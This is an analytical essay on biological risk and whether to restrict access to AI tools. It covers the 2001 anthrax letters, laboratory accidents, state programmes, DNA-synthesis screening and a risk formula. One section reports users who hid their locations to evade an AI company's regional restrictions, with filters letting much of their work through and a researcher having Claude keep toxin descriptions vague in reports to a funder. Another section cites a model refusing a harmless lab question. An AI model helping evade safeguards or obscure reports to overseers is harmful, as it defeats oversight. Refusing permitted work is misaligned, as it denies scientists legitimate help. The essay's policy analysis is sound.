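In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Eleven people developed the inhaled form of the disease and five died, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid about $5.8 million.

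The scientific part of the case rested on four rare mutations in the spores from the letters. Investigators looked for them in more than 1,000 samples collected from laboratories, found all four in only eight, and traced those eight to a single flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed this work. It found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish the origin of the spores. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not fully explored that possibility. If the spores did come from the flask, somebody had also grown them again after they left it.

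The committee did not judge the rest of the FBI's evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, so it reached no conclusion about his guilt. Even a perfect genetic match would have identified only a flask, and by the FBI's count more than 100 people could have had access to the material. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* states as fact that an Army employee sent the letters, but this is more accurately described as the government's conclusion, which has strong but untested support.

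If the FBI was right, a programme to protect people against anthrax gave the attacker the training, equipment and material that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that Ivins had a long history of mental illness, which would have ruled out a security clearance if the Army had known about it. A simple background check would probably have missed this history, but a closer look at his medical records might have found it. However, screening staff this way would exclude many harmless people and discourage others from seeking treatment.

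### Accidents and the growth of laboratories

Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 accidental laboratory releases between 1901 and 2024. Fifty-six infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. The list includes mistakes in making vaccines. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a licensed company in California, sold polio vaccine containing live virus. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, but it left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten.

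The most far-reaching of these accidents was probably the return of an influenza virus in 1977. The virus closely resembled strains from about 1950 and had been absent for two decades, which suggests that somebody had kept it in a freezer. It spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Most experts now think the virus escaped during laboratory work or a vaccine trial in China or the Soviet Union, though nobody has identified where. Leaving aside COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed, no other pandemic has such a widely accepted link to human error.

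In 1995 a mosquito-borne disease infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Dhawan and colleagues report that the virus was identical to one that nearby laboratories used to make diagnostic materials, and many investigators think it escaped from one of them.

The count of seventy includes only accidents that somebody noticed and published. Secret programmes hide their accidents. Careful laboratories report more of theirs, so a long list can be a sign of good supervision. American laboratories working with select agents reported 639 possible releases from 2004 to 2010, which led to 11 infections among staff, no deaths and no spread outside the laboratories. Most accidents are therefore minor, and the danger comes mainly from the rare one that involves a contagious pathogen and goes unnoticed for a few days.

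The number of American laboratories grew with biodefence spending after the anthrax letters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 415 high-containment laboratories registered for select agents in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. By then, nearly 15,000 people were approved to handle the agents. The government had responded to the attack by training and equipping many more people to work with dangerous pathogens, and years later the FBI blamed the attack on an insider.

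A small risk per person adds up across a workforce of that size. If each of 15,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of deliberately releasing a pathogen, the chance of at least one release in 20 years would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300,000 ≈ 26%

With 5,000 people, the risk from insiders would be about 10%. The rate is invented, but this risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of insiders, just as the risk from malicious users of a model grows with the number of those users. The formula leaves out the benefits of the same expansion, which also produced vaccines and people who know how to respond to an outbreak.

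The number of American institutions registered for select agents has since fallen, but other countries have been building laboratories for the deadliest pathogens. In 2023 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation highlighted a warning from the biosecurity researcher Greg Koblentz's group that the boom in these laboratories was raising the risk of accidents. The group counted 51 laboratories of the highest safety level in operation, about twice as many as a decade earlier.

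More laboratories can also mean more people who catch each other's mistakes. In 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered live anthrax spores in a sample it had received from an Army laboratory in Utah, which had labelled the spores as dead. The Army's own safety tests had missed the problem. The Utah laboratory had been making this mistake for over a decade, and live spores had reached nearly 200 other laboratories, though nobody fell ill.

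### American assessments of other states

The US State Department (2025), which judges countries' compliance with the treaty every year, is most certain about the programmes in Russia and North Korea. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is renovating a military institute that once studied viruses as weapons. It says Iran has not abandoned its intention to do weapons research and keeps civilian laboratories it could use for this. The department is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins and cannot tell whether China ever eliminated its old weapons programme. It thinks China can probably use public AI tools for work relevant to weapons. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, wrote in March that the threat from biological warfare capabilities continues to grow.

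These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition for its "lack of any conclusive evidence", as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported. The US was right to suspect that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, which UN inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, but the mobile weapons laboratories that the US described before invading in 2003 did not exist.

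Intelligence offices also sometimes publish material that is not a considered assessment. In June 2026 ODNI released slides about laboratories in Ukraine. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) found that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product and that two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

The assessment of Russia deserves more weight than the others, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and Russia still keeps outsiders away from its main military sites. This history and secrecy do not prove that Russia has an active weapons programme, but it would be imprudent to plan as if every state laboratory did only what it declares.

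### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company found worrying. It believes no AI developer had published such evidence before. Two cases involved experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. In the third, a laboratory wanted to study how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity. The last two involved designing toxins. In all five, users from places where Anthropic does not offer Claude hid their identities and locations to get around its regional restrictions. One operator regained access within days of being banned.

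The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the applicants were civilians, but the experiments were to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic then discovered that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

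Claude helped much more in some cases than in others. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks the help was mostly clerical. In the third, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not block it, partly because the project aimed to weaken the virus. They also let through most of the work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

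Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries partly for that reason. Every project could also have served medicine or surveillance for new outbreaks. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the military institute, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic's evidence when he called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work.

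The five cases are also weak evidence of how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account without the names, and the company has an interest in its conclusion that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological help. But it also stressed that its filters let most of the work through in three of the five cases, which a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to do.

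### Affiliation as a test of trust

An ordinary credential check would probably have approved many of these scientists if they had worked in a permitted country, because they had professional projects and some had access to high-containment laboratories or state funding. In the first case, the military institute was part of what made Anthropic suspicious, but a reviewer who checked only whether the applicant had an affiliation would have counted it in the applicant's favour. An affiliation can be useful information if the reviewer asks which institution it is, who controls the work and whether outsiders can see the results.

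Requiring an affiliation may also remove very few dangerous people. Suppose 100,000 scientists apply for a restricted model and 1,000 of them have no institution. If malice is equally common in both groups, turning away the unaffiliated removes only 1% of the malicious applicants. The rule would remove half of them only if malice were 99 times as common among the unaffiliated. It would remove a larger share if the whole public applied, because most malicious applicants might then be unaffiliated, but it would still admit the malicious applicants with the best equipment.

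An institution can protect against a rogue employee, since colleagues may notice something wrong and a contract can require the employer to watch for insider threats. These safeguards don't help if the employer itself wants the dangerous work done. A biosafety committee or a second signature might have stopped someone like Ivins, but a military institute can provide whatever signatures are required. To judge the institute, a company would need to investigate its funding, publications and relationship with the armed forces, which is closer to intelligence work than to customer service.

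Volz also reports that Weber would limit such models to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea. Screening by country would have excluded Biopreparat's scientists, while an interview would not have. But the insider whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters worked for the US Army, and most of the accidental releases did not involve hostile intentions in any country.

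### Inspection, deterrence and liability

Supporters of restriction can reply that governments know where institutions are, so they can inspect them, deter them and make them pay for harm.

Inspection works best within a single country. American agencies have safety and security guidelines for laboratories that receive federal money or handle listed pathogens, and GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compares the American approach with those of other large economies. There is much less inspection between countries. The treaty's lack of inspectors weakens both detection and deterrence, according to *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, an American military research institute. Members promise to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but the State Department counted only a little over 110 of 186 that did so in 2024. Russia has filed reports for decades without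 mentioning its military sites.

Inspectors with strong powers can find a hidden programme, as they did in Iraq, but Iraq had just lost a war and could not easily refuse them. The International Science Council (2025) argues that dual-use research makes it impossible to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a country has weapons, even with good access. It would instead use inspections to build confidence, discourage cheating and investigate specific suspicions. These more modest aims would still have been useful at Sverdlovsk, where a single visit by independent doctors might have disproved the story about bad meat.

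Deterrence is probably the best argument for trusting states more than lone attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a plan that the research organisation RAND published in August 2026, with nine overlapping defences, including deterrence and managing access to information and materials. RAND considered six kinds of attacker and events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. It found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, whereas threats can deter a state more easily than a zealot, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A government has territory, an economy and citizens to lose, and a contagious weapon might infect those citizens too. As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union never used a contagious weapon against another country,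 though it spent years preparing to.

Deterrence requires identifying the attacker, and a state might hope that its attack would pass for a natural outbreak. The Belfer Center thinks threats of punishment are becoming less sufficient as more actors gain the ability to attack. It proposes adding resilience, so that attackers expect to fail. Threats also don't prevent accidents like the release at Sverdlovsk, which happened because workers hadn't replaced a filter.

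Liability has worked on companies but has had much less effect on governments. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay damages to injured children, which gave every vaccine maker a reason to test more carefully. The United States settled with the widow of the first person killed by the 2001 anthrax letters for $2.5 million, without admitting fault, and the Sverdlovsk victims' families were given forged documents. OpenAI does not require an indemnity from government bodies if the law forbids them to sign one. Governments, potentially the largest source of harm, may therefore be the hardest to sue.

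AI could increase these dangers, although supporters of restriction are right that the dangers existed before AI and that closing a model to amateurs does not by itself make a military laboratory more reckless. A model that drafts a research plan in an hour could save time for a laboratory that already has trained staff and live viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They were most worried about less-skilled actors, including states. The survey records informed opinion and does not measure the risk, but it suggests that access rules should cover weak states as well as amateurs.

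### Secrecy and rivalry

If fewer organisations hold the strongest tools, they may become more secretive and more suspicious of each other. This has some historical support. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek wrote in a memoir that Soviet scientists thought the announcement was a trick. The Soviet government could not or did not want to confirm that the Americans had stopped, and it went on to build Biopreparat. Secrecy also affected scientists who had nothing to hide. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Western researchers avoided discussing a laboratory origin for the 1977 influenza because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese scientists.

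ODNI describes a similar problem in space. It expects American improvements that make satellites safer to create a "security dilemma", in which competitors feel threatened and develop new weapons in response. Biodefence could have the same effect, because a laboratory that tests a vaccine against a dangerous virus needs the virus, and a foreign government can't see what else the laboratory does with it. An AI model for biology that one country reserves for its own institutions could look just as threatening, even if those institutions use it only to develop medicines.

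There is little direct evidence about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises run for RAND with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Because the organisers wrote this race into the scenario, the exercises can show how officials might respond to one, but not how likely it is.

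Ten laboratories, however, are easier to inspect than 1,000, and they employ fewer people who might make a mistake or mail a pathogen. Biopreparat was secret even though it had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, while American research on anthrax and Ebola produced more papers and involved more organisations after 2002. In these two cases, secrecy depended less on how many organisations did the work than on whether they worked for the military and whether outsiders could examine what they did. A small group of institutions that publishes its safety record and admits foreign scientists could be less threatening than a large group that does neither.

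AI companies can now see some of what such institutions do. Anthropic learned of a planned virus project at a military institute from a grant application, without an inspection, and shared its findings with government authorities. Such monitoring may help a country find out what its rivals are working on, but it also gives those rivals a strong reason to use models that no American company can monitor.

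## Whether restrictions hold when capable models are openly available

A military laboratory that doesn't want Anthropic to read its grant applications can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and so can a lone attacker or the retired biochemist. Restricting a tool hinders each of them only to the extent that the best substitute they can find is worse. If a free model is nearly as good, attackers and honest scientists who switch to it lose almost nothing.

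Restricting an easily replaced tool can mainly burden people who were never a danger, because they follow their institutions' rules about which substitutes they may use. A hospital may forbid its staff to use Chinese models, and a university may have approved only two suppliers. Scientists there have to fill in the access forms or do without the restricted tool, while an attacker can download a substitute. The forms take just as long to fill in when the restriction protects nobody.

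### Safeguards on biological AI tools

Most biological AI tools have no safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard, and another in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of the tools with high potential for misuse, 61.5% were fully open source.

The 3% figure appears to come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, counting filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covered more models and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 released since September 2024. Over half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose. Of the leading general-purpose models,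 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other notable or lesser-known biology models.

These counts rely mostly on what developers wrote in their papers, and they don't measure whether the safeguards work. A low percentage isn't alarming in itself, because some tools, such as a program that predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat, don't need safeguards.

The other two figures are more worrying, though they describe very few tools. They come from an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", for case-by-case assessment. The 23% figure represents the 13 Red tools, and the 61.5% figure represents eight of those 13. The ratings reflect expert judgement of what the tools could do, and nobody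 has shown that an attacker could cause an epidemic with any of the eight.

Chan and colleagues report that the same analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Developers of the riskiest tools shared them about as openly as other developers did, whereas graded access would require them to be more careful.

### What open-weight models will answer

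General-purpose models differ just as much in how often they refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest closed model refused 96.4% of the restricted questions in the BioTIER test, while the strictest open-weight model refused 47.1%. The most permissive open-weight model answered about 95% of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. However, the test counted confident wrong answers as answers, so the figures show how often models answer restricted questions, not how much the answers would help users.

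*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, September 2026) describes a small comparison of AI models. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how a soap-like compound helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes a pathogen's DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick scored its answer 75%. Four open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%.

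Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% on their highest effort setting, but Opus 5 ran one setting lower. On that lower setting, the open models scored between 60% and 75%, so Opus 5 tied for first place. The clearest difference was in price, as Opus 5's answer cost $2.15 and DeepSeek's better answer cost five cents.

The comparison used one question and one judge, who had also written the question, and a different subject might have produced a different ranking. It still shows that a refusal to answer a harmless question need not stop a scientist who is willing to try another model. Fable passes many biology questions to Opus 5. If an open model answers those questions as well as Opus 5 does, the filter gives professional biologists a reason to move their work to a system that no company monitors.

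Open models also help people protect their ideas. The two-person enzyme company could run one on a rented computer without leaving a month of unpublished designs with an AI company.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

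The estimate that open models lag by four months may be too low. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that it uses a generous definition of catching up. A forum essay, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some services that host open models may run them badly, which would lower their scores and make the gap look larger than it is.

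How far open models lag varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI had found in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found open models four or five months behind on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

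None of these estimates is for biology. The British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 in July focused on its cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best available estimate of the lag in biology is therefore four to eight months, taken from general tests and other fields. Biological AI tools seem to follow a similar timetable, since Boltz-1 appeared six months after AlphaFold 3. For general-purpose models, the lag could be longer if open developers have poorer biological data, or shorter if biological capability depends mostly on published papers that every developer can use.

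SecureBio could probably narrow this range. It already combines several biology tests into one score, so it could measure how long open models took to match each closed model's score. It would have to test the closed models without their filters, because refusals lower their scores.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still think the delay is worth having. It gives defenders time to prepare, perhaps using the stronger model.

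The benefit depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose that an ability becomes dangerous once it is available in an open model, and that better defences halve the yearly risk from it every *H* months. If restriction keeps the ability away from attackers for *T* months, the share of the total future risk that it prevents is

1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*)

With a delay of six months and defences that halve the risk every two years, restriction prevents about 16% of the total. If defences take five years to halve the risk, it prevents about 7%. If nobody improves the defences, it prevents none, because the same danger starts six months later. These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that nobody misuses or steals the model during the delay.

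Cybersecurity provides a precedent. According to SecureBio, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, and they used the time to find and repair weak systems. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. UK AISI has also warned that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

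Most biological defences take much longer to deploy than a software fix, which can reach millions of computers overnight. Six months is too short to fit air filters in a country's schools or approve most new vaccines, but it may be long enough for DNA suppliers to update their screening software, or for a government to run an exercise and buy more masks. The lag between restricted and open models also recurs with each new generation. If it stays at about six months, vetted defenders will always have somewhat better tools than an attacker who relies on open models. That helps only if the vetted group includes the people who build defences, some of whom work in small laboratories.

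Restriction could also be worthwhile if only the strongest models are dangerous. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's newest model, with its biology filters switched off, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Experts scored 21.6%. The leading model in spring 2025 already scored 43.8%, about twice as much as the experts. Open models that trail by eight months have probably passed that score by now, assuming they have kept pace in biology.

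If a model as knowledgeable as those of early 2025 is enough to make a novice dangerous, it is too late to prevent this by restricting closed models. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models gives some reason to doubt that such a model is enough. Restrictions would still work against a danger that requires a newer model, such as one that can stand in for a missing specialist throughout a long project. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether Mythos's access rules protect against much.

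### Checks on synthetic DNA

An attacker with an excellent open model still needs materials, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can refuse an order no matter what software the customer used to plan it. Screening orders is therefore less vulnerable to the spread of open models.

Screening consists of two checks. In the sequence check, software compares the order with genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives, so a specialist usually examines a close match to decide whether the order is dangerous. In the customer check, the supplier confirms who the buyer is and, if the sequence is worrying, asks what it is for. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene that the supplier would refuse to send to a stranger.

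Checks on customers and on the sequences they order can both fail. Chan and colleagues report that, in tests, researchers have used AI to get past sequence screening and limits on training data for biological models. Suppliers therefore need to keep improving their screening software, and checking customers matters more as sequence screening becomes less reliable.

The funder Sentinel Bio lists its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily. Finally, it wants suppliers and governments to keep enough information private that an attacker can't easily tell which companies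 might let an order through.

A rough calculation shows why secrecy alone would not be enough. If 80% of suppliers screen orders, and their screening catches 90% of dangerous ones, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time. An attacker who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal led to a police investigation, that chance would fall to 28%. The value of screening therefore depends a good deal on whether suppliers report suspicious orders and warn each other.

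### Screening laws in the US, the EU and Britain

Many large DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 under an industry group's rules. American law has long restricted who may possess certain dangerous viruses and DNA that could produce them, but no federal law required suppliers to check what they sold.

On 5 November 2026 the US government published a national screening policy (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should apply in full by October 2027.

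The policy applies only to government-funded researchers. The virologist at an American university would have to use an approved supplier for federally funded work. The enzyme company and the biochemist, who spend their own money, would not, and neither would an attacker. The first people bound by the policy are therefore among the most closely supervised buyers in the country. Esvelt told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder, and he hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. That could happen, because a company may find it easier to screen everyone than to separate federal customers from the rest.

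Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, named other gaps. The policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy old ones back. Scientists can also alter existing DNA without ordering any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for making the policy work, and the Stanford biologist Drew Endy doubts that it will get enough money to do so.

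NTI, the non-profit that published Carter and Butchello's framework, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress would have to act to cover privately funded buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced such a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

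The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and national governments agree. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 under which suppliers should check sequences and customers.

American rules may have effects abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This incentive would be strongest for companies that sell a lot to Americans and would hardly affect a supplier that serves only its own country.

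### Who is stopped and who pays

Screening and model restrictions can compensate for each other's failures. In the earlier example of an attacker who needs a plan, skill and materials, a model tripled the danger by improving the plan. Screening that cut the chance of getting the materials from 10% to about 3% would return the danger to its original level, even if the attacker got the plan from an open model.

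Neither measure does much against a state, which can train its own specialists and make its own DNA. Screening also can't stop insiders who already have a dangerous pathogen. It would have made no difference to Aum Shinrikyo, which grew natural bacteria, or to whoever sent the anthrax letters. Screening is meant to stop people from making a virus they can't obtain any other way, the danger that worries Esvelt most.

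Screening DNA orders usually burdens honest scientists less than filtering AI models does. A model's filter may interrupt any biology question, including one from a student who will never enter a laboratory. A DNA supplier checks only people who place orders, and most orders don't resemble anything dangerous. Suppliers also have a reason to resolve doubts quickly, because they earn money when they approve a customer.

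Customers without an institution still have a harder time. Even if the biochemist wants a harmless enzyme gene, a supplier may refuse to open an account for a private person or deliver to a home. The community laboratory could place the order instead, if it has an account and someone willing to take responsibility for its members. Checking a new customer takes about as long for a $100 order as for a $100,000 one, so a supplier may decide that small buyers aren't worth the trouble. Esvelt says the new policy will also give biosafety officers much more work, and a community laboratory may not have one.

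A shared credential would help with this. A trusted body could verify the biochemist or the community laboratory once, and every supplier could accept the result. Suppliers would still examine each sequence, so a dishonest member with a valid credential couldn't order whatever they liked. AI companies could accept the same credential, although they couldn't tell from it what a user intended to ask.

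## When concentration lowers total biological risk and when it raises it

Access rules and DNA screening can reduce the danger from individuals and small groups. They can also slow the people who build defences, and they may change how states and large institutions behave. A formula with seven quantities makes it possible to weigh these effects against each other:

R = (Ns × ps × Hs + Nf × pf × Hf) × (1 − d)

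R is total biological risk, in expected deaths per year. N is the number of actors, p is the chance that a given actor causes a serious release in a year, and H is the number of people that release would kill without defences. The letter s marks the small actors, and f marks the few large ones, such as state programmes and major laboratories. Vaccines, masks, early warning and other defences prevent a share d of the deaths.

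The values that follow are illustrative. Suppose a million small actors each have a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing a release that would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that 100 large actors each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a release that would kill a million. Each group causes a serious release about once a century, but the small actors add 1,000 expected deaths a year and the large ones add 10,000. If defences prevent 30% of these deaths, R is 7,700.

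In the restricted cases below, access rules remove 90% of the danger from small actors.

| Illustrative case | Small actors | Large actors | Defence (d) | R, deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30% | 7,700 |
| Restriction, nothing else changes | 100 | 10,000 | 30% | 7,070 |
| Restriction, weaker defence | 100 | 10,000 | 20% | 8,080 |
| Restriction, pf 10% higher | 100 | 11,000 | 30% | 7,770 |
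| ps ten times higher, no restriction | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30% | 14,000 |
| ps ten times higher, restriction, no defence | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 11,000 |

### Where the balance tips

Restriction saves 630 lives a year in the base case if nothing else changes. But defences work against releases from everyone, including the large actors, so each percentage point of defence saves about 100 lives a year. Restriction therefore lowers total risk, R, only if it reduces defence, d, by less than about six percentage points, which keeps d above about 24%.

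Restriction fails to lower total risk if it removes more than about a fifth of the protection that defences provide. Community laboratories alone almost certainly don't supply that much. A rule that also slowed universities, or shut out the scientists of many countries, might come closer to removing a fifth.

The result is even more sensitive to the large actors. If restriction makes each of them 10% more likely to cause a release, perhaps because secrecy and rivalry lead them to take more risks, they add 1,000 deaths before defence, more than the 900 that restriction removes. R rises to 7,770 even though defences are as good as before. Any increase in pf above 9% outweighs the benefit. Concentration could instead lower pf if fewer users meant closer inspection, and a 10% fall would bring R down to 6,370.

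If small actors are ten times as likely to cause a release as in the base case, they are as dangerous as the large ones, and restriction removes 9,000 of 20,000 expected deaths. The defences were preventing only 6,000, so restriction would lower R even if it eliminated every defence. This also holds if ps is only five times its base value, because the danger from small actors is then half the danger from large ones.

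For other values, let S be the small actors' expected deaths before defence and F the large actors'. Restriction removes a share r of S and raises F by a share g. If defence doesn't change, restriction lowers total risk when

r × S > g × F

It is easy to overestimate r, because it is the share of the danger that restriction removes, not the share of users it excludes. A rule that excludes 90% of users might remove only a small part of the danger if determined attackers find another way in. Open-weight substitutes also reduce r. If r were 20% instead of 90%, restriction would save 140 lives a year in the base case, and losing a little over one point of defence would cancel that gain.

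Governments can also concentrate the dangerous work itself by closing laboratories. Halving the number of large actors in the base case would cut R to 4,200, a far bigger reduction than restricting the small ones would achieve. That reduction disappears if the remaining 50 take over the others' work and each becomes twice as likely to have an accident. The forum essay *forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* treats accident risk as proportional to the amount of research. If that is right, closing laboratories lowers risk only when some of the dangerous work stops or moves to safer laboratories.

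### What the formula leaves out

H is an average, so a few enormous events can largely determine it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic kills. Most gave an average of 1–4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowered that range to 0.4–1.1 million.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses an insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events occur at random times and vary randomly in size. The average yearly loss is the frequency multiplied by the average size, as in the formula above. But a one-in-100 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths both average 1,000 deaths a year. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, because the world might never recover. It is unclear which group is more likely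 to cause such an event. The design tools that Sandbrink expects to increase the maximum possible harm are most useful to skilled teams, but states are easier to deter.

Failures can also happen at the same time. This doesn't change the average number of releases, but factories that can supply vaccines for one epidemic may not be able to supply them for three at once. Concentration can make losing control of a dangerous model less likely. If ten companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing control of an equally dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%, compared with 1% for a single company. But if all vaccine laboratories depend on that single company, they all stop work when its model goes down.

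The formula treats its quantities as separate, but people use the same tools for attack, routine research and defence. A better general-purpose model could raise ps, pf and d at the same time, and a restriction could lower all three. Even ps combines willingness and ability. In a model of lone attackers, Righetti varied each of these for people with a science or engineering degree. When only ability changed, so that 10% of them could make a virus, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only willingness changed, so that one in a million would try, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When both changed, they exceeded 100,000. Willingness and ability may well rise together, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable.

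The comparison also omits change over time. Suppose defences improve by one percentage point a year without restriction and by half a point with it. Restriction saves 630 lives in the first year, but its advantage shrinks each year because defences improve more slowly. After about 11 years the restricted world becomes more dangerous, and after about 21 years restriction has caused more deaths in total than it prevented. If small actors became more capable during those years, the advantage would last longer. Defence might also get harder for reasons unrelated to access rules. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* warns that defenders' one remaining advantage over attackers, better access to resources, may shrink as technology spreads.

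Total biological risk covers only releases caused by people, but the same defences also protect against natural epidemics. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Teams most often estimated that the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years was 0.3% to 0.35% a year. With eight billion people, that is at least 240,000 expected deaths a year. If d fell from 30% to 29% for natural epidemics too, expected deaths would rise by about 3,400 a year, over five times what restriction saves in the base case.

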